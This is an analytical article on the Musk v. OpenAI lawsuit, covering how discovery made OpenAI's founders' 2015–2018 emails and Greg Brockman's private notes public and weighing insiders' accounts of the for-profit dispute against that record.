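# What the Musk v. OpenAI court record confirmed and contradicted in insiders' accounts of OpenAI

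## The lawsuit and how OpenAI's private records became public

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and against two of his co-founders. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Its declared purpose was to create advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and its founders worried about any single person or for-profit company controlling the technology. By 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), they were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others would not give it to him, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion,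 according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that the gifts created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He said Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, broke that duty by moving the nonprofit's employees and intellectual property into the for-profit company, leaving the nonprofit a shell, and that they grew rich from it. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to AP and Michigan Public, the defendants answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that the donations came with no conditions, and that Musk himself had supported a for-profit subsidiary. They said he sued because he could not have sole control of OpenAI and wanted to hurt a competitor of xAI, the for-profit AI company he launched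 in 2023.

Before the lawsuit, outsiders knew what happened inside OpenAI mostly from accounts that former employees, directors and founders gave to reporters, podcast hosts and authors. Many of these accounts concern November 2023, when the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it and then took him back within days. In the lawsuit, several of the same people testified under oath, and their old messages were entered into evidence.

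### The people

- Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, funded its early years, sat on its board until 2018 and is the plaintiff.
- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, runs it as chief executive and is a defendant.
- Greg Brockman, also a co-founder and defendant, is OpenAI's president and kept a private journal.
- Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and sat on the board that fired Altman.
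- Mira Murati was chief technology officer and served briefly as interim chief executive when the board removed Altman.
- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, was a director who voted to fire Altman and lost her seat when he returned.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was a director who voted the same way and left the board at the same time.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, also voted to fire Altman but stayed on the board afterwards.
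- Rosie Campbell is a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety and policy.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were the independent directors in 2023, that is, the board members from outside the company's management.

### Chronology

- 29 February 2024: Musk sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court. He later withdrew the suit.
- 5 August 2024: Musk sued again, in the federal trial court for Northern California. The complaint, Musk (2024), runs to 83 pages and names Altman, Brockman and a string of OpenAI companies.
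- 9 April 2025: OpenAI (2025) answered the complaint and countersued.
- July to November 2025: The two sides fought over documents and witnesses, and lawyers questioned Sutskever and other insiders under oath.
- January 2026: Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial. The court released a large body of evidence that it had kept confidential, including excerpts from Brockman's journal.
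- 27 April 2026: Jury selection began in Oakland. Musk took the stand the next day.
- 18 May 2026: The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, an unofficial summary, wrongly dates the state suit to February 2023. *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman*, a state court filing, gives the date in its caption as 29 February 2024.

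The case narrowed before trial. Musk brought dozens of claims, and the judge chose three for an early trial because of their importance to the public. She dismissed his racketeering claims in August 2025, and according to AI Law Wiki, he dropped his fraud claims days before the trial. The jury heard claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

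This narrowing also limited the evidence, because a party can demand only material that bears on its claims. When Musk's lawyers asked for OpenAI's documents on the 2023 firing, a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who often handles disputes over evidence) ordered the company to hand them over. *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running digest of the case by the legal news service Law360, reported in July 2025 that the judge did so because the firing was "relevant" to the charitable trust and fraud claims. An insider's complaint about OpenAI was much less likely to enter the record if it had no bearing on the company's charitable purpose or on what its leaders had told Musk.

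### What the verdict decided

The jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and had hundreds of exhibits to consider. They began deliberating at 8:30 in the morning and had a verdict by 10:23. All nine agreed that Musk had missed the deadline for suing under the statute of limitations, which was three years, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that jurors concluded he had known enough to bring the case years earlier.

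The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disregarded its answer. She immediately adopted it as the court's decision, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed, because the court had dismissed the breach claim itself. The second phase, in which Local News Matters had expected the judge alone to decide remedies, stopped midway. Musk had asked the court to return as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and unwind the for-profit structure.

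No court has decided whether the allegations were true. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. Both sides have claimed more than the verdict established. Musk wrote on X that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. But a finding that he could have sued earlier over certain conduct does not establish that the conduct was unlawful. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jurors answered no question about Musk's motives.

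In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case early. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court grants when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. She said there was "plenty of evidence" to put the fraud claim to a jury, Law360 reported. This meant that a jury might have believed Musk, not that she did.

Musk lost because he had sued too late, but the trial still produced a large amount of evidence, including testimony about OpenAI's conduct. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers declined to split the trial and told the parties that the jury would also decide whether Musk had sued in time. If she had first held a short trial on timing alone, with the same result, most of that testimony would never have been heard. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer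 who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but that the worst documents about its governance would remain public permanently.

### The appeal and the counterclaims

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He also accused the judge of using the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May 2026 he had only announced a plan to appeal, though some coverage says he had already done so. The appeal faces two obstacles. First, appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact. Second, a losing party must ordinarily wait to appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim in the case, and many claims that were not part of the spring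 trial remain. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, said he expected to ask the court for permission to appeal without waiting.

OpenAI's counterclaims are among the unresolved issues. They concern a $97.4 billion takeover offer that a group led by Musk made in February 2025. OpenAI calls it a "sham bid" meant to stir up the press, and alleges that someone leaked it to the media before it reached OpenAI's board. Reuters reported that the company wanted the counterclaims decided in the same accelerated trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them in August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). But later that month a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait before it could demand evidence about the offer, and the trial went ahead without the counterclaims.

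As of December 2026, reports of a filed appeal or of any ruling on the counterclaims are hard to find, so both are best treated as open. There has been no ruling on the allegations themselves, but an appeals court that sided with Musk on timing could send the case back for one.

### How a private document reaches the public

Most of the papers from the case passed through several stages, and each has a legal name.

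Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can force the other, and outsiders, to hand over documents and answer questions. Courts enforce these demands, but the process can be slow. In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce key planning documents about its change of structure, despite OpenAI's objection that the documents could influence future takeover bids by Musk or investments by Microsoft. Outsiders receive a subpoena, a formal demand that carries penalties for refusal. Process servers and investigators for Musk's side tried 11 times to hand one to Murati in person, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge let them send it by Federal Express instead, according to Law360.

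A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath before trial, recorded in a transcript and often on video. Sutskever was a reluctant witness. The court ordered him to sit for a second session, and he tried to limit what he would say and to set conditions on a key document. A magistrate judge refused to let Musk start contempt proceedings against him. Days later Gonzalez Rogers, losing patience with Sutskever's challenges to the order, told him to "exercise more restraint".

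Documents and transcripts from discovery go first to the opposing lawyers, not to the public, often under a protective order, which is a court order limiting who may see or use them. A document is more likely to become public once a lawyer makes it an exhibit by attaching it to a court filing or showing it to a witness or jury. Even then, the court may keep the filing confidential, or "under seal". The court can later unseal such filings, which releases them to the public. The largest such release in this case came in January 2026.

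During the trial, the US District Court for the Northern District of California required lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day. When they played recorded testimony, they had to supply a transcript by the end of the business day so that the testimony would enter the official record. Documents that were not admitted did not become public this way, and in the same order the court told the parties to negotiate over sealing Microsoft's proprietary papers.

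Papers from the dispute therefore became public in three different ways, and the label "court records" blurs them.

A party to a lawsuit can publish records itself, without a judge's involvement. OpenAI did this in March 2024, days after the first suit, when it posted some of the founders' emails on its website. The company chose the emails and wrote the commentary around them.

A party can also attach its own copies of documents to a filing. Musk had sent or received many of the early emails, so he already had them and could file them without anyone's permission. A document filed this way carries a case number and looks official, but its presence in the file shows only that one side thought it would help its case.

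The remaining way is compulsion, where the law requires a party or witness to hand over a document or answer a question. The papers on Altman's firing and Sutskever's second deposition were obtained this way. Brockman's journal very probably was too, since OpenAI resisted a later demand for it. In February 2026, after excerpts had come out in the Musk case, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York also demanded the journal, and OpenAI called the request a "severe invasion of privacy".

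The court can be credited only with the release of records that someone was compelled to produce. Whether a record was compelled or volunteered also affects how to read it. People who publish their own papers leave out the ones that hurt them. When papers are compelled, the opposing lawyers decide which to file, and they look for damaging ones. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their case on liability and Microsoft had eight, so the trial showed what three teams of lawyers chose from far more material.

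### Grading the support for a claim

No court ruled on the allegations, so a reader has to weigh an insider's claim directly against the evidence. Each claim falls into one of five categories.

1. Supported by a contemporaneous record. An email, message, note or minute bears the claim out, and its writer wrote it when the events happened, before anyone expected a lawsuit over them.
2. Supported under oath by another person with first-hand knowledge. Someone other than the insider testified to having seen or heard the thing directly.
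3. Only repeated under oath by the same person. The insider told the press or a podcast, then told the court.
4. Contradicted. A contemporaneous record, or a witness with first-hand knowledge, conflicts with the claim.
5. Not tested. The case produced no evidence either way.

Contemporaneous records rank first as evidence because their writers could not shape them to suit a trial years later. Testimony is weaker because memory fades, and by 2026 nearly every witness had a reputation, a friendship or a fortune at stake; Brockman put his own holding in OpenAI at about $30 billion. A message in which a director complains that Altman misled the board proves only that the director thought so at the time and did not invent the story afterwards. Proving that Altman did mislead the board takes independent corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not rely on the person who made the claim.

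The same caution applies to witnesses. A witness has first-hand knowledge if they were in the room or received the message, and second-hand knowledge if they are repeating what someone else said. If three people testify that Altman told Murati something untrue, and all three heard it from Murati, she is still the only source. Their testimony does add some weight, because a witness under oath can be prosecuted for lying and has to answer the other side's questions.

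A contradicted claim may still be true. An old email usually deserves more trust than a conflicting account an insider later gave on a podcast. But when two people who were both present give opposite accounts under oath, it is uncertain who is right.

If the case did not test an insider's claim, the claim's absence from the trial is not evidence for or against it. Some insiders' claims fell outside the three legal claims at trial, and the judge kept others from the jury. She would not let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher who testified as an expert, use the word "extinction" when he described the risks of advanced AI, because she thought it would prejudice the jurors. The lack of testimony on that subject reflects her ruling and has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

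## The founders' emails and Brockman's notes: who wanted a for-profit OpenAI

Musk and his co-founders fell out in 2017 over how to structure and fund OpenAI, and have since given opposite accounts of the dispute. Musk says he funded a charity and that Altman and Brockman took it from him. He accuses them, in AP's words, of "shifting into a moneymaking mode behind his back". At the trial he called himself "a fool" for donating, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026).

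OpenAI's leaders say that all the founders, including Musk, agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. They say Musk insisted on controlling it and left when they refused. On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI attributes the lawsuit to Musk's jealousy and his regret at having left.

The emails and notes from those years are better evidence than either side's account, but each side chose which emails to publish, so the source of each email matters.

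### Who released the emails

The best-known emails came out in three batches. Each time, the side that published them already had them, and no court had forced anyone to hand them over.

OpenAI's March 2024 post printed four exchanges with Musk from its own files, dated 2015, 2016 and 2018, but only summarized the decisive talks of 2017. Readers could not see that Musk had ended those talks by telling the others to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or leave.

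Musk released a much larger batch of emails in November 2024, when he amended his complaint. It includes messages between him and Shivon Zilis, an employee of his who acted as his liaison to OpenAI, later sat on its board, and is the mother of several of his children. Zilis joined the lawsuit as a plaintiff in the same amended complaint, according to a March 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), so the emails were the plaintiffs' own papers. Discovery did not force Musk to release them, because he filed them months before the March order, which OpenAI (2025) described in an October 2025 motion as coming "before discovery".

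OpenAI answered on 13 December 2024 with *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), which included more emails and some text messages between Brockman and Zilis. OpenAI blacked out names and whole paragraphs, and it was selective in other ways. It quoted Musk's doubts about a nonprofit in November 2015 but left out an email he sent that month asking for one. Its account of September 2017 left out Zilis's report to Musk that the other founders were willing to keep the nonprofit, although Musk had already made that report public.

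Discovery later added evidence that hurt both sides. It produced Brockman's private notes and, very probably, the messages between Musk and his own staff that appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of trial exhibits. OpenAI had no other obvious way to get those messages.

### 2015 and 2016: a nonprofit, with early doubts

Altman first approached Musk on 25 May 2015, writing that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

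A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including the two of them, would decide how to use it when the right course was unclear. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

Musk's views on structure were mixed that autumn. On 20 November 2015 he told Altman that the proposed setup did not seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. But in another email that month he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity and nothing else, which would put any surplus into cash reserves. Each side can therefore quote these emails in its favour. The founders chose the charity, and OpenAI's founding certificate stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

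Musk later argued that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. The emails weaken his claim about open source. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to start being less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it would be fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." In May, Brockman told him that OpenAI might generate revenue one day.

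By the end of 2016 Musk doubted the nonprofit too. He was worried about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and in December he wrote to colleagues at his brain-implant company, Neuralink, that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". The Verge listed this email among the exhibits. Musk sent it without pressure from OpenAI's founders, nine months before the quarrel he now describes as a betrayal.

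### 2017: the cost of computing power

The price of computers pushed the founders towards a company. OpenAI was training an AI system to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and found that progress depended on how large an experiment it could run. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more computing hardware to stay competitive. OpenAI needed ten times its current number of graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, within a month or two. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to ensure computing power was "not a constraint".

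A month later Sutskever set out the costs. OpenAI had 600 of these processors and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost about $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially. He thought it was possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a human, for less than $10 billion in hardware. A charity could cover the next year's costs with donations, but it had no obvious way to raise billions.

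The founders began discussing OpenAI's structure almost at once. On 13 July Brockman met Musk and texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018 and, later, a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. That night Musk wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

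Brockman's text is second-hand evidence of what Musk said, but Musk's own emails support OpenAI's claim that he willingly took part in the move towards a for-profit.

### The fight over shares, control and the top job

For the next six weeks the founders negotiated over who would own and run the new company, and control was the hardest point. After meeting Brockman and Sutskever in August, Zilis told Musk that they would let him have more control if he gave the company more time, or less control if he gave it less, but not more control for less time. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control over AGI, with Musk giving up his majority after two or three years. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

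Also in August, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, told Musk that he had held back the usual $5 million quarterly donation, and Musk told him to keep holding it. Musk continued to pay OpenAI's rent until September 2020, but the large payments stopped while the talks were still going on.

Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the company. That month Birchall sent Musk a table of proposed shareholdings that gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Birchall described it as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal, so they were at that point prepared to give Musk a majority.

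Musk wanted to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders. OpenAI's December 2024 post quotes him as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but his sentence continued, "but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. He calculated that at 16 he would have a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. The post includes the whole email further down, but its summary makes his demand sound more permanent than his own wording does.

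Musk then had the company set up. He texted Zilis and others that it was time to start "creating the OpenAI B Corp", which he had promised Brockman and Sutskever. The founders used "B corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. On 15 September Birchall registered one for Musk under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The registration is the strongest documentary evidence against the idea that Musk only ever wanted a charity.

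Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" that he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control but had shown them during the negotiation how much it mattered to him. They said OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator if he chose.

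Brockman and Sutskever had other reasons for distrusting Altman. They wrote that they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise, meaning that they could not tell what he wanted. They said he kept changing his reasons for wanting to be chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a report of a secret deal in which Brockman and Sutskever would give Altman the title and he would agree to resign under certain conditions. The email confirms that the title was in dispute but does not mention a deal.

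Brockman and Sutskever also admitted to Musk in September 2017 that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and said this was why they had not pushed harder over control.

Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would not fund them further until they made a firm commitment to stay. The earlier terms, he added, were no longer available. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to Lawler (2026), OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk was so upset by the concerns about control that he "literally" grabbed his things and stormed out. Savitt's description is a lawyer's, but it fits the tone of the emails.

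Zilis then reported to Musk that Altman was "great with keeping" the nonprofit. She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever would continue with it too, though they knew they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. Musk later based his fraud claim on these assurances. He had demanded a nonprofit only after failing to get a for-profit on his terms, but the others had told him they agreed to it.

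### Tesla, and Musk's departure

The truce lasted about four months, during which the founders looked for donors and considered an "initial coin offering", a way of raising money by selling a new digital currency to the public. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that he would not support the coin offering and that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In its heading for this email, OpenAI wrote that Musk had said OpenAI would fail "unless we merged into Tesla", his car company. This overstates the email, in which Musk named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested possibly doing both.

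Musk soon settled on Tesla as the way to fund OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla the year before, wrote to him that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google on its current funding. Karpathy thought the most promising option was for OpenAI "to attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that car sales would pay for the research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, said Karpathy was right, and called Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". Gonzalez Rogers later attributed the "cash cow" phrase to Musk, but Karpathy wrote it. Musk did adopt the proposal, which would have tied the charity's research to a for-profit car company that he ran.

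Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. That November, he explained why in an email to Gabe Newell, the head of a video game company. He wrote that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to act as a counterweight to Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead", but he did not mention a stolen charity. *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026), a courtroom post on The Verge, reports similar testimony from Brockman, who said Musk had told him he would build a competing AGI effort inside Tesla and saw no hope for OpenAI.

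Musk kept a source of information at OpenAI. When Zilis asked him by text whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing", he said yes and added that he would try to move three or four OpenAI employees to Tesla. This makes it harder to believe that the later changes happened without his knowledge. On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk the terms of the planned for-profit, OpenAI LP, and Zilis forwarded them to Birchall, who called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement, and Musk asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the company.

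But Altman did not tell Musk everything. He wrote that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", while the cap on their profits was above $250 billion. OpenAI also moved all its staff and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer. In October 2022, after reading that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and said the company had seen no other way to raise the money. So Musk's grievance was real well before he sued, even if he had known for four years that a for-profit was coming.

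### Brockman's private notes

The emails record what the founders told each other, but Brockman wrote his notes for himself and often included things he did not say. Gonzalez Rogers stated in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the notes came out in discovery. The two sides disagree on what to call them, and Musk's team uses "diary". Fortune (2026) used "personal notes" and called them the most damaging evidence that OpenAI's founders had lied to Musk.

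Brockman wrote the most quoted line in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", while considering whether to accept Musk's terms. Before that, he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. He also noted that accepting the terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, reported that Brockman wrote this entry days after telling Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which would make the assurance look false. The judge dated the entry only to September 2017, and Sherwood News gives 21 August 2018, evidently a slip for 2017. The wording suggests that Brockman was still deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, which he could hardly have been doing after Musk withdrew them on 20 September. He most likely wrote it in the weeks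 before the assurances, while all four founders were openly negotiating over a for-profit company. If so, the entry is good evidence that he wanted to be rich but does little to show that he was deceiving Musk.

On the stand in May 2026, Brockman described the moment as "a fork in the road" where the founders could either give Musk total control or raise money as a for-profit without doing so. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to convince the jury that Brockman was greedy. *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Molo asked why Brockman had not donated most of his stake of almost $30 billion to the nonprofit. According to Sherwood News, Brockman hesitated and said he had asked Altman how to give money away. Molo also produced a 2015 email in which Brockman told a possible donor that he would give $100,000 himself. Brockman admitted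 that he never had, but denied that he had lied.

Brockman's "fork in the road" fairly describes the choice he faced, but it does not explain away the line about a billion dollars, because he listed "the economics" as one of two reasons for refusing Musk. OpenAI's public account gives only the other, the danger of one man controlling AGI.

### How the notes helped send the case to trial

The notes from 6 November 2017 matter more to the question of honesty, and they contributed to the ruling that sent the case to a jury.

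In March 2025, before discovery, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to block OpenAI's change of structure while the case went on. She had only the emails at that point. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called them "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, and that she saw signs Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

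In October 2025 OpenAI asked the judge to end the case without a trial. It argued that the assurances of September 2017 could not support a fraud claim. OpenAI wrote that Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit and Brockman's reported support for it were "at best, expressions of present feeling", not statements of fact. The public copy of the motion blacks out most of the passages about the 2017 talks.

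Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument on 15 January 2026. Under California law, a person who makes a promise with no intention of keeping it can be liable for fraud. Brockman's notes, she wrote, "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about the nonprofit. That possible reading was enough for a jury to hear the claim, but she did not decide whether it was correct. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff making the stronger claim that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances.

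The notes were only one reason for the trial. The charitable trust claim went forward because the two sides disagreed over whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. The jury never decided the fraud claim that the notes supported most directly, because Musk had already dropped his fraud claims.

### OpenAI's complaint about context

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published the day after the ruling, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed the snippets from his court filing beside longer extracts from the notes. The accusation is plainly right about one snippet, but for others the context helps OpenAI less than it claims.

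| Words Musk's lawyers quoted | What surrounds them in the notes | What the context changes |
|---|---|---|
| "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" of that kind, as a "B-corp or C-corp" | It reverses the meaning. Musk was planning a for-profit company. |
| "we truly want the b-corp" | Shortly before, Sutskever said he could be "made happy in the non-profit world" | It softens the meaning. This was a preference, not yet a decision. |
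| "we weren't honest with him in the end" | Brockman was imagining a future "very nasty fight" over a conversion | Little. He expected that Musk's complaint would be correct. |
| "pretty morally bankrupt" | Brockman had just called the meeting with Musk the best it "could have gone" | He was rejecting the idea of converting without Musk, not planning it. |

Musk's lawyers used the truncated "philanthropic" phrase to argue that he had insisted that OpenAI remain a charity. Gonzalez Rogers used it the same way in her summary of the facts, which she described as undisputed. According to the call notes from September 2017, Musk also said that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form" alongside the new company, which is close to the structure OpenAI has today.

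The passage about lying is the most important one. Brockman and Sutskever were working out what to tell Musk. According to OpenAI, he wanted them to commit to the nonprofit on terms that included two more board seats for him. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He did not want to say it because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Musk's filing ended the quotation there and left out Brockman's next line, which sets out what they should say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape."

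Together, these lines show Brockman trying to avoid making a false promise. He did not write that he had lied or planned to lie. When Gonzalez Rogers paraphrased the passage, she left out the "three months later" condition, making the passage sound more like a confession than it is.

Brockman then seems to have followed the plan in what he told Musk. The judge quoted another sentence from the same exhibit, in which Brockman recorded telling Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit "and to fundraise there". OpenAI's extract omits that sentence and has a gap just before Brockman's notes of Musk's reply, so even the fuller version that OpenAI published is incomplete.

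Although they avoided making a false promise, Brockman's notes suggest they were not candid with Musk. Brockman had just written that they truly wanted a for-profit company and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected that if they converted OpenAI to a for-profit without Musk, Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about it. OpenAI now says their preference for a for-profit "was not a secret" and that they shared it with Musk and his staff. But it published no message from that autumn in which they did so, and Brockman's prediction is hard to reconcile with that account.

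Brockman's later writing makes this worse for OpenAI. Days after the meeting, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit". On 31 January 2018, he wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. But he also told Musk in that email that investors were very interested and that Altman was working on a way to raise money from them. OpenAI's reply on context doesn't address the "our plan" entry or the line about a billion dollars.

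Brockman testified that when he wrote in his journal that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, he was thinking about voting Musk off the board, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. He said that doing so would have served the mission, but that it would have been "hard to look at yourself in the mirror". Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports Brockman's testimony that he and Sutskever decided against removing Musk. The same journal entry supports this account, recording Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out". But the sentence after the one about stealing is "to convert to a b-corp without him", so the conversion troubled Brockman as well as the vote. Musk left on his own, and the others created the for-profit a year later.

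The full text best fits an account between the two sides' versions. In November 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company without Musk, knew he would object, and chose words that were true but incomplete. The notes do not show that the founders were lying when they gave their September assurances, but they also do not support OpenAI's statement that "no one ever lied to Elon."

### How much of each account holds up

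Records from the time show that all the founders wanted a for-profit OpenAI, and that Musk was among the first. He questioned the nonprofit in December 2016, agreed in July 2017 that it might no longer be right, had a for-profit company registered that September, and wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla in February 2018. His own messages contradict the story that he was a donor who wanted only a charity. They also confirm OpenAI's claim that he demanded majority ownership and control of the board, though he described that control as temporary.

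Altman sent Musk the terms in 2018, which partly contradicts Musk's claim that the change happened behind his back. The claim holds up better for the details, especially the size of the profit cap and the transfer of staff and technology. In March 2023 Musk posted that he had given OpenAI about $100 million, but at the trial he put it at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. That is a little over a quarter of the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020.

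The records do support Musk on two points. His co-founders told him in September 2017 that they would continue with the nonprofit, but within seven weeks Brockman was writing privately that they wanted a for-profit and wanted Musk gone. The records also contradict the high-minded part of OpenAI's account. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk directly that they objected to giving one person control over AGI, but Brockman was also calculating what the deal would be worth to him.

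OpenAI says Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, spoke of his children controlling AGI, and gave the others his blessing to raise billions when he left. The notes and emails it published do not record any of these conversations. Thezvi, who often criticises Altman's honesty, nevertheless judged Altman's account of the break with Musk to be the more accurate one. That judgement is right about what Musk wanted, but the best evidence for Musk's claim that the others were not candid with him comes from Brockman's own notes, which OpenAI would not have published if Musk had not sued.

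## Whether revenue displaced research and safety: employees' accounts and Microsoft's records

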